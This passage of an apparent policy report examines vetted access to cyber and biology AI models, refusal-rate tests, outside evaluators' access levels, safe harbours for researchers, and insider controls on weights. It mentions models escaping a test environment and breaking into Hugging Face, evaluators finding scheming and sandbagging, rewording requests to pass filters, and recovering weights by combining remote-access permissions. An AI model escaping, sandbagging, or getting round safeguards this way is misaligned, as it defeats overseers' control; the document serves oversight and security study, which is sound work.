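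OpenAI's rules on client work differ from Anthropic's. Daybreak users may test systems they don't own if the owner has explicitly authorised it, but they may not give customers access to the model or build it into a product. Larger firms can use a partner programme instead. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* lists CrowdStrike, which uses OpenAI's cyber models to assess risks in customers' cloud systems, and Cisco, which is testing both tiers in its scanners.

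GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on 5 November, requires additional approval. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that it went first to a small number of approved customers because of concern that it could make cyberattacks much worse in the wrong hands. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that the approval comes with stricter account security and closer monitoring. OpenAI also trained the model to respect the user's instructions about which systems it may touch, after its models escaped a test environment in the summer and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code. This training is meant to keep the model from going further than an honest tester wants, but a dishonest user can still list the victim's server as one the model may attack.

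### The completion test

In August OpenAI published a measure of how much difference the tiers make. The company wrote requests for advanced hacking work, such as chaining exploits, bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ordinary account | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Blue | 2.0% |
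| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Red | 95.0% |

The first two rows compare the same weights with and without the system-level safeguards. Removing the safeguards raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point, because the model itself still refused 98% of the requests. Further training had a much larger effect. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained partly to refuse less, completed more than 47 times as many requests as Sol did with Blue access.

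The figures don't show that the filter is useless, because two safeguards can each work by themselves, and removing one doesn't show how strong it is. To measure the filter alone, OpenAI would have to put it in front of GPT-5.6-Cyber and count how many of the 95% still got through. That count would also indicate how much protection remained if someone without approval reached the model.

The four figures don't measure how much Blue helps the people it is meant for, because the test consists of the kind of work that OpenAI reserves for Red. Blue is for malware analysis, incident response and checking patches, where the model itself refuses less often and the filter causes more of the refusals. The React example from May fits this account, because a vetted user got an exploit from the same GPT-5.5 that ordinary users had. But that is one example, and OpenAI didn't publish a completion rate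 for everyday defensive requests. OpenAI also warns approved users that the model or the filter may still refuse their requests.

The difference between 57.3% and 95.0% may be larger in practice than it looks, because a penetration test is a series of steps and one refusal can hold up the rest. If a job needs ten such requests and each succeeds independently, GPT-5.5-Cyber would complete all ten about 0.4% of the time (0.573¹⁰) and GPT-5.6-Cyber about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The true figures are probably higher for both models, since real testers reword refused requests. Still, the calculation helps explain why researchers complained about the earlier model even though it complied more than half the time.

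The test measures whether a model responds, not whether its exploit works. Results on tests of skill were mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits and at judging the severity of new ones. It did worse at finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes partly to shorter reports. ExploitBench is a harder test in which a model must build a full attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Sol with Blue access did best on it under the standard limit of 300 turns.

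Sol with Blue access refused nearly everything in the completion test but wrote exploits in this one, probably because its refusals depend on how a task is presented. It seems less likely to refuse a research exercise in a sealed environment than a bare request for a tool to bypass a password prompt. If so, the 2.0% applies to only one style of request, and an attacker who copied the style of a research exercise might succeed more often.

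The test also lacks a count of harmful requests that a model should refuse, and one of OpenAI's examples shows how hard that would be to construct. The request was for a program that bypasses the Mac's password store and decrypts Chrome's cookies, which can keep a person logged in to websites. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. In May OpenAI had listed credential theft among the things it still blocked for vetted users. A red team may need such a program to show how an intruder would move through a company, and a thief would request it in the same words. A model that completes 95% of such requests can't distinguish the red team from the thief, so the decision has moved almost entirely to the people who approve applications.

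### Biology

OpenAI rates the GPT-5.6 models High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). Its separate access programmes for biology resemble the Blue and Red tiers.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is the form for requesting this access to its general-purpose models. An applicant must represent an organisation whose mission fits the research, and may use the access only for the purposes in its application. Because OpenAI can't see inside a laboratory, the terms ask the organisation to vouch for its own internal controls, including channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, separation of duties for privileged roles and a named person who watches for insider threats. The organisation must also report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

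Approved users still face some limits. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions. Under it, models may give more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, which have both beneficial and harmful applications, but still block answers connected with weapons.

GPT-Rosalind is more like Red. It is a separate model for biology and drug discovery, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) sets three conditions for access: beneficial research, sound governance, and a secure environment limited to approved users. OpenAI opened it to qualifying American companies in April and to eligible organisations worldwide in September. OpenAI presented it mainly as a more capable model. It beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks in LABBench2, a test of research skills, but the announcement gives no figure like the 95.0% for how much less the model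 refuses.

None of these programmes accepts individuals, although both companies admit them to the lowest cyber tier. The difference makes sense because many useful security researchers work alone and can point to flaws they have reported, while laboratory biology usually takes place in institutions that already have safety officers.

Users approved for cyber work remain subject to the biology safeguards in every tier of Anthropic's programme. This follows the principle of least privilege, since a CVE credit is evidence that a firm finds software flaws, but not that its staff have a reason to ask how a virus spreads. The separation also limits the damage from a mistake, because the biology safeguards still apply to an impostor who fools the cyber reviewers.

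Giving vetted users fewer restrictions is easiest to maintain when the restrictions sit outside the model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can use. Anthropic offers Mythos through two programmes, one for security teams and one for life scientists, and can relax one set of safeguards for each. A company that instead trains a model to refuse fewer hacking requests should test whether the training has also weakened the model's refusals in biology.

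### Who decides who gets in

The model developer makes most decisions, and applicants have little power to contest them. If an individual's identity check for Daybreak fails, OpenAI's support staff can't override the result or explain the checks behind it. A commercial contract doesn't guarantee access. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but it may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

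Some criteria depend on things an applicant can't change. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could force it to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Daybreak isn't available in every region.

The checks can also go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, withdrew Blue from the affected individuals and asked them to reapply, with no guarantee of getting it back. Any honest researchers among them lost access through no fault of their own.

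Cloud platforms affect who can use an approval, although they don't choose who qualifies. Customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft first have to prove that they control the cloud account. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support the human review that Anthropic normally requires, so most Bedrock customers can't use the programme there. Coding tools from other companies can offer the two lower tiers but not Specialized Access.

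In June 2026 the US government began to help decide who could use some advanced models. Officials had worried about AI-assisted hacking since Anthropic's warnings about Mythos in April. Early in June, President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary framework for vetting advanced models before release. Days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the administration barred foreign nationals from using them, and the company took both offline for everyone. On 26 June OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration could use GPT-5.6 Sol, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). There were about 20, and OpenAI didn't name them. The same day, the government allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

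OpenAI still decided what each role may do (PA in the classical model's notation), but the government now had to approve additions to the list of who holds the role (UA). A company can defend its choice of users by pointing to published criteria. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the administration was choosing company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the action against Fable. Fable was still offline after the government had released Mythos, the more powerful of the two models.

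OpenAI complied but said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, and it launched the GPT-5.6 models worldwide about two weeks later. The US government still has a narrower role. It works with Anthropic to review every new application for Specialized Access in depth, which is why that tier has no target time. Glasswing members moved into the tier without a new review for current models. Many of them had joined to scan their own software, and Anthropic now says that most organisations doing defensive work on critical infrastructure don't need this tier. These members have it because they joined early, and people in any organisation commonly end up with more permissions than their work requires in this way.

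### The case against selective access

Critics also object to the companies' power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that security firms used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now compete on access to models as well. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Selective access also lets the companies sell their most dangerous capabilities while keeping them from the public, so the cautious choice is also profitable. The caution may be sincere, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a refusal protects the public or the business.

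The companies also sell security tools, in competition with some of the firms they vet. In late October, OpenAI told members that it would use data from Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if users had opted out of sharing. Users feared that their methods would end up in a rival product. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that they could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse, though the original wording had been broader.

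Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported in August that many defenders who do get in have met high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by widening their programmes. Anthropic went from about 50 organisations in April to open applications in October, and OpenAI says it expects access to broaden as its checks on identity and approved use improve.

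Their main defence is that defenders need time to repair flaws, because other companies will soon have models with similar abilities, some with downloadable weights that no access programme can control. Anthropic describes Glasswing as a way to give defenders that time. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so wide access should help defenders more. If that is right, it also counts against strict vetting, because each honest firm that waits or fails the evidence test leaves flaws unrepaired. The case for wide access is weaker for the Red models, which OpenAI trained specifically to develop exploits.

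To decide how strict the vetting should be, it would help to know what share of admitted users misuse their access and what share of rejected applicants had honest work to do. The programmes' published rules contain neither figure. An outside body with no commercial interest in the answer could collect both. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent organisation, with members from companies and government, might eventually be best placed to run large security projects. Shevlane made a similar proposal for access decisions in 2022. For now, Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own vetted users, and Anthropic shares the decision with the US government only in its highest tier.

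## What access do outside evaluators need, and how do they get it?

Outside evaluators want to know what the restrictions block and how well they work, whereas vetted users want fewer restrictions so they can do their own work.

Chen, the outside evaluator, can send requests to the released and unreleased versions of the model, but only with every safeguard on. Suppose Chen sets the new version 100 hacking tasks and it completes four. Let a be the share of tasks that get past the safeguards, and let c be the share of those that the model has the skill to complete. The result shows only that

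a · c = 0.04

If a = 1 and c = 0.04, the safeguards stopped nothing and the model is bad at hacking. If a = 0.05 and c = 0.8, the model is very good at hacking and can help anyone who gets around the safeguards. A company could release the first model with hardly any filter, but the safety of releasing the second depends on its safeguards.

Chen can tell the two cases apart by testing a helpful-only model. If it completes 80 of the same 100 tasks, c is about 0.8. But Chen can't use this model to measure a, because it lacks the safeguards being tested. To measure a, Chen needs the version the public will use, including its filters, and has to attack it as a criminal would, because plainly worded requests don't show whether the safeguards stop other kinds of attack.

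The calculation assumes that both versions are equally skilled, which may not be true. GPT-5.6-Cyber, for example, refused less often than the standard model but was worse at finding flaws. An evaluator should therefore ask how the company made its helpful-only version and whether it scores as well as the public one on harmless tasks.

Even then, the test gives only a lower bound on c. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that success at a task proves an ability, while failure may only reflect poor testing. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. When Project Naptime put better software around the same model, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. To rule out misuse, evaluators have to be better than attackers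 at drawing out a model's abilities. Helpful-only access and fine-tuning give them an advantage, which they lose if somebody steals the weights.

### Model access, information and time

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues divide what an evaluator needs into model access, information about the model, and time. They combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the one before.

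| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | queries before release, versions saved during training, helpful-only version, raw reasoning, filters that can be switched off | fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, choice of sampling method, token probabilities, the filters' responses | full access to activations, gradients, logits and filters, fine-tuning towards any goal |
| Information | topics in and left out of the training data, system prompt, statements about internal tests, list and performance of safeguards | how the company ran its tests, settings for tools and sampling | contents of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds, rules for staff access |
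| Time | at least 20 business days | at least 20 business days | more than 20 business days |
| Might suit | minor updates, low-risk models | large gains in capability | step-changes in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

Gradients are numbers that show how a small change in the input or the weights would alter the model's output. They let a program search for a successful attack instead of guessing.

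AL1 lets evaluators find obvious dangers before release without seeing the model's internals. But their results depend heavily on how they phrase their requests, and they can't reliably find backdoors through queries alone. A dishonest evaluator could also use the helpful-only model for a real attack.

AL2 makes measurements more precise. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. With queries alone, Chen would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it, since 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. If the service reports token probabilities for any text Chen supplies, Chen can multiply them to get the answer's probability from one request. This works only for wording that Chen already has in mind. Fine-tuning helps with other answers, because it can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden. AL2 also increases the risks. Token probabilities can reveal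 a model's hidden dimension, and an evaluator's notes on how to defeat a filter would be useful to anyone who stole them.

AL3 lets evaluators look for dangerous abilities inside the model even when its answers never show them. It is also the level at which part of the weights is easiest to reconstruct. At every level, the company's staff have to spend time supervising the evaluators and answering their questions.

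Charnock and colleagues found that one aspect of access can rarely replace another. Full documentation won't reveal a backdoor that shows only in the activations, and an evaluator with a week can't make much use of a thousand pages of internal reports. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for companies today. The time row in their table is less helpful because it hardly distinguishes AL1 from AL2. They also describe AL1 evaluators as having too little time to repeat their tests, although the table gives them the same 20 days as AL2 evaluators.

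Papers label the same kind of access differently. Charnock and colleagues count a helpful-only model as black-box access because the evaluator still sees only outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts it in a separate category, "outside-the-box", together with training data, source code and custom fine-tuning. A "black-box evaluation" may therefore test the public product or a model with no refusals at all, so readers need a list of what the evaluator could do.

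### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that evaluators need more than the ability to send a model inputs and read its outputs. With only that access, they can try just a tiny share of the possible inputs, and they choose that share by guesswork. They can't test a filter separately from the model behind it. If they ask the model to explain an answer, the explanation may not match how it reached the answer. A company that knows the test questions can also fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

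Access to a model's internals, such as gradients and activations, allows stronger tests. Some of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who used gradients to build an attack on an open model and then tried the same text on the closed one. With gradients for the closed model, they could have searched for attacks on it directly. Internals can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. Querying the model can only add examples in which it didn't do so. But if a good classifier can't tell from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model probably can't be adjusting its answers to match.

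The blogger mathbabe, who audits algorithms for a living, defends black-box auditing in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She argues that an audit should establish whether a system harms people, and that finding the cause is a job for the engineers who repair it. In her view, auditors who did both would have a reason to look for problems they could be paid to fix. She also denies that black-box auditors have to guess at inputs, because her company uses records of how a system has treated real people. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. One advantage of queries is that they show how the system will behave in use.

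The reply works well for an algorithm that has screened patients for years. An unreleased model has no records of past use, and the harm that matters may come from one user in a million who words a request in a way nobody has tried. Finding no problems in a set of ordinary queries is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe. The objection about causes is also weaker here, since an evaluator who knows why a model refused a request can judge whether it would comply with a new wording.

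Black-box testing has found more since then than the title *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* might suggest. Project Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 100% without access to its internals. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside evaluators who could read raw reasoning identified cases of scheming and of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Some of those cases might not have been visible otherwise. Reading the reasoning isn't full proof, because, as Casper and colleagues noted, what a model writes about its thinking may not be what produced the answer.

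Other successes needed a little more than queries. OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers several versions of their filters, and details such as the filters' scores and known weaknesses, so that the testers could find flaws more accurately. The evidence for full access to internals comes mostly from open models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Casper and Tlaie both co-wrote the Charnock paper, so it isn't independent support for their argument for deeper access.

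On this evidence, evaluators should first ask for a helpful-only version of the model, its raw reasoning, the ability to fine-tune it, and the filters' scores. A company can provide all of these through an interface. Access to activations matters most when evaluators suspect that a model is hiding something and can no longer trust its written reasoning.

### What companies grant

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asks for similar access. It considers a helpful-only version of the model essential, alongside the version the company plans to release, and wants to fine-tune the model and switch safeguards on and off. It also asks for regular talks with the staff who know the model best, the results of internal tests, and guarantees that the company won't log its requests.

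Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build advanced models, is more cautious. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) matches the model version to the purpose of the test, much as Chen's example requires. An evaluator attacking the safeguards should get a model with representative safeguards and a list of known weaknesses, so that no time is wasted rediscovering them. For open-ended tests of capability, a representative version "may be sufficient", and one with limited safety training may be helpful. The report recommends giving evaluators only the minimum information they need. The institute and the companies therefore agree on what a helpful-only model is for but disagree about how often evaluators should get one.

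OpenAI normally gives outside evaluators models that are ready for the public, and grants deeper access when it considers this necessary. For GPT-5, organisations that tested hacking and biology worked with versions with and without safety mitigations. Some evaluators could see raw reasoning or were given zero data retention, meaning OpenAI didn't store their requests and answers. In a separate exercise, biologists tried their own scenarios on a helpful-only model and judged how much it would help a novice. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside evaluators, and payment never depends on the result.

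OpenAI's control over publication is a bigger limitation. Evaluators sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. Under the contract excerpts it has released, the outputs of any model version that the public can't use at the time of publication are confidential. A helpful-only model never becomes public, so an evaluator needs OpenAI's permission to publish the results that best show the danger. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but the model will probably be obsolete by then. OpenAI has let several organisations publish their reports, including METR, which measures how long and difficult a task a model can complete on its own.

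*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that companies grant outside evaluators access at their own discretion, often allow only queries through an interface, and give very limited access to model internals, training data or source code.

### What the EU Code promises

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models commit to giving outside evaluators some of the access that they would otherwise give at their own discretion. Signing is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the law. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting access to models, start on 2 August 2026.

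The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) grants evaluation teams "adequate access" to a model. This includes, as appropriate, activations, gradients, logits, raw reasoning and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. The teams should also get relevant training data, the results of earlier tests, and enough computing power and time. Their tests must bring out at least as much of the model's capability as likely misusers could.

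Before release, a company that signs the Code has to bring in independent outside evaluators unless one of two exceptions applies, and the company makes the first judgement about whether one does. The first exception is for a model that is no riskier than one the company already considers safe, based on quick benchmarks and a comparison of the two models' characteristics. That older model may have gone on sale before the Code existed and never gone through its full assessment. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the second exception, which excuses a company that can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

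After release, the Code requires the company to give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable public version, its raw reasoning, and the matching version with the fewest mitigations. The company must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators. It may not train on their tests without permission, and it may not normally block publication for more than 30 business days. These terms are much better for evaluators than those in OpenAI's published contract excerpts, but they apply to testing after release.

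The words "adequate" and "appropriate" leave much room for interpretation. Charnock and colleagues suggest their own reading, in which AL1 matches what the Code calls best practice, AL2 matches the state of the art, and AL3 covers methods that go further. According to the European Commission, companies that signed the Code have set up a taskforce under the Commission's AI Office to apply it consistently. The taskforce could settle on a definition.

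### How long evaluators get

The Code says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues treat this figure as a minimum, although the Code offers it as an example.

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed. An AI model did much of the research and the author spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain mistakes. The list leaves out every test whose length nobody published. These are its entries for 2025 and 2026, without Microsoft's tests of GPT-5, since Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI:

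| Model and release | Evaluator | Disclosed period |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks, starting four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | less than a week |
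| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US government testers (CAISI) | one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US government testers (CAISI) | one week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

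None of these evaluations lasted 20 business days. The longest was METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which took about 15. METR received the model exactly 20 business days before release, but it isn't clear whether it kept access until the release. Companies therefore give evaluators less time than AL1 requires, even where they give more model access than it requires.

Short access periods limit what evaluators can conclude. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and it gave no formal assessment. Evaluators with little time can still run their existing tests, but they have less opportunity to design tests for a new model's particular behaviour.

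Longer testing periods can delay a release, and the company may keep changing the model while the evaluators work, so that they end up testing a different version from the one the public gets. The UK AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its work on an earlier, similar model and using the final days to check that the results still hold. Nobody has yet settled how similar the two models would have to be.

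### Deep access without handing over the weights

Companies could let evaluators work with activations and gradients at the company's offices or through a secure remote connection, or they could run the evaluators' tests themselves.

On-site work gives evaluators the most freedom. They work in a secure room at the company and use the model's weights on its machines, but can't take the weights away. Casper and colleagues compare this to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, also prefer on-site work but call it unfeasible for now, because governments may fear that foreign inspectors are spies and no international body exists to reassure them. That is a good reason to doubt that states will soon accept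 compulsory inspections, but a company can still invite an evaluator it already trusts. Tlaie and Farrell recommend such voluntary visits in the meantime.

With remote access, evaluators send programs to the company's servers, which run them on the model and return the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if evaluators can run any computation they like but can't copy the weights. The difficulty is deciding which results are safe to return. In the 2024 attack on OpenAI's interface, customers recovered one layer of weights W only in the scrambled form W · G, because they couldn't see G, the internal numbers that entered the layer. An evaluator who may read activations can see them. If the service also returns the layer's output, Q = W · G, the evaluator can calculate

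W = Q · G⁻¹

and has the layer exactly. Two harmless-looking permissions together amount to a permission to copy weights. The service can reduce this risk by returning a test's final score instead of the raw numbers, but evaluators sometimes need the raw numbers. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure in which the company can object to a particular request and somebody else decides.

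A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer's hardware whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. It could hold the developer's weights and the evaluator's tests together without showing either side the other's material. Tlaie and Farrell considered this the most promising technique but didn't know whether it could handle models with billions of parameters. They judged homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, far from ready for language models. Neither technique helps if an evaluator accidentally posts an access key online, so remote access still needs the ordinary controls that the RUSI taskforce lists, such as credentials that expire.

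In the last design, the evaluator has no access to the real model. The company supplies a mock model and mock data, the evaluator develops a test on them, and the company runs the finished test on the real model and data. OpenAI used a related arrangement before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models. It wanted to know how dangerous the models could become if somebody fine-tuned them for harm, and few outsiders had the equipment to try. OpenAI ran the experiments, and outside evaluators spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results. OpenAI changed the procedure in response to their comments and published which recommendations it had accepted and why it had rejected the others.

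Under this arrangement, the evaluator has to trust the company's account of what happened. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that reviewing a method won't catch mistakes in carrying it out, whereas repeating a test often does. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, can confirm that the company has the right model on its disk, but not that it used that model for the test. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle confirm this, since they let someone prove a calculation without revealing its contents, but Tlaie and Farrell found it unclear whether they would work for the largest models. The company also sees the test questions, which it could train on. A simple remedy is to let the evaluator choose a few tests and repeat them on-site.

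### Researchers without an agreement

Most people who test a model have no agreement with the company. They use ordinary accounts, and they need to when studying the public safeguards, because those safeguards might work differently on a special account. They also have to send the kinds of requests for which companies suspend accounts.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that fear of suspension or legal action discourages outside safety research. They didn't think companies' own access programmes were an adequate substitute, since a company that picks its researchers can leave out its critics. They proposed two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to take legal action against good-faith safety research that follows its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it also protects those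 researchers from losing their accounts.

The EU Code has since adopted part of this. Companies that sign it promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against outside evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats, and they must follow the company's published procedure for reporting flaws. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains this promise, and Meta refused to sign.

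The promise appears in a passage about evaluators whom the company has selected from applicants, so it may not protect researchers who never applied, the group Longpre and colleagues were most worried about. Uninvited researchers can apply to vetted-user programmes instead, but these are for security or biology work and don't protect people who attack the model's own safeguards.

The legal safe harbour still works fairly well when misusers claim its protection, because a court or the company can examine afterwards what someone did. Ana could call herself a researcher, and her requests for an exploit would look just like Chen's, but if she used the exploit on a real server, she would have broken the conditions.

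The technical safe harbour is harder to defend, because it applies while the requests are still arriving. It gives Ana more tries, although she gets no new permissions and the filters still apply to her. If each attempt has a 2% chance of getting past the filters, her chance of succeeding at least once is 18% if her account is suspended after ten attempts, and 87% if she can make a hundred.

Registration would limit this. A researcher could describe the planned tests to a university or another independent body before starting, and the company could exempt that account from suspension up to an agreed number of requests. Using an independent body would prevent the company from excluding its critics, and the cap would limit how many requests someone could make by lying about their plans. If researchers don't register, the company can still suspend their accounts first and offer a quick appeal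 to someone who will look at the evidence. This would delay honest researchers by a few days but require misusers to explain their requests.

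## What may the developer's own staff and testers do?

Dita, the internal tester, already has the helpful-only model that Chen, the outside evaluator, has to request from the company. Some of her colleagues can also access the weights, the public product's system prompt and every account's safeguard settings. Ana has to get past a filter to obtain an exploit, but an employee who administers the filter can turn it off.

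Staff are the most privileged users because most controls operate at the interface and staff work behind it. Someone who copies the weights can run the model outside all the other controls. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, studied how to protect weights and found that a thief who had them would need only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run the model without restrictions. It estimated the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

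An insider can also do harm without copying anything. A change to the public system prompt or to a filter affects every user at once. RAND's study covers theft but not tampering, so a company could follow all its advice and still let one engineer rewrite the prompt. An honest engineer can do the same harm through carelessness, and so can a thief using the engineer's account.

### Which duties to keep apart

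Five duties matter most: training the model, running the tests that decide its release, changing its safeguards, approving the release, and reading the logs. The classical rule of separation of duty forbids these pairs for any one model:

| One person who may | could |
|---|---|
| train the model and run its release tests | train it on the test questions |
| train the model and approve its release | release it whatever the tests found |
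| train the model and change its filters | weaken its refusals and also the filters meant to catch the result |
| run its release tests and change its filters | relax the filter on their own account, as Dita could with p5 |
| run its release tests and approve its release | ignore a bad result that nobody else has seen |
| change its filters and approve its release | approve their own change |
| change its filters and read its logs | be the only person who reviews that change |

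No one may hold two of the first four duties for the same model, so a release needs at least four people. An engineer who trained one model may still test another. The approver can also read the logs, because approving a release makes no changes that a log reviewer would need to catch. Trainers and testers also need the records of their own work, but someone else should review those records too.

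OpenAI, which has published part of its arrangement, says an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are adequate and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, while a board committee oversees safety and security. This separates assessment from approval, but the leaders who receive the recommendations also run the business, which has an interest in releasing the model.

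These rules restrict accounts, and an engineer may now have AI agents with their own accounts. If an agent can approve what its engineer proposes, one person controls both steps, so the company should count an engineer and their agents as one person. A related problem arises when an engineer writes a change with the same model that reviews it, because the model may overlook the same mistake both times. In May 2025 Anthropic was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files.

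### Two-person authorisation for weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 study and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker. Protection against insiders begins only at SL3, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at SL2. At SL3, a company stores the model weights centrally, gives staff software for using them without copying them, requires more than one person to approve sensitive access, and runs a programme to detect insider threats. These measures also help against outsiders who pose as staff.

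The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights couldn't be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. If each person has a one in 1,000 chance per year of misusing their access or having their account stolen, the yearly chance of at least one such incident is about 3% with 30 people and 26% with 300. RAND suggests that restrictive software can ease the conflict between security and access, because an engineer who can run the weights but not export them poses less risk.

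Anthropic implemented two-person authorisation in 2025 as part of its ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections for its more capable models. An employee who needs access to a model's weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person to authorise the request. Access expires automatically. Anthropic expects this to make it less likely that one compromised account will expose the weights.

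The standard's commitment on dishonest employees is narrower and covers only "basic insiders", defined as people without access to the systems that process the weights. It excludes anyone who has or can request such access, and therefore everyone who uses the two-person procedure. The procedure may still stop some of them, but only if the second person reads the stated reason and sometimes refuses.

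Anthropic counted more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the limit were 100 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 20 days to remove a two-terabyte model, which would give the company time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed about this measure too. Some thought it was very useful and cheap, while others thought it didn't work and would seriously harm legitimate use.

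By 2026 the leading companies had reached roughly SL3, according to the commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Outsiders can't easily check that estimate. Anthropic, for example, describes most of its controls in a few words each. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's levels from weights to know-how, such as a better training method. They mainly recommend dividing this knowledge so that few people have all of it. They expect the restrictions at the two highest levels to change how the organisation works, because know-how also spreads through conversation.

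### A prompt that one person could change

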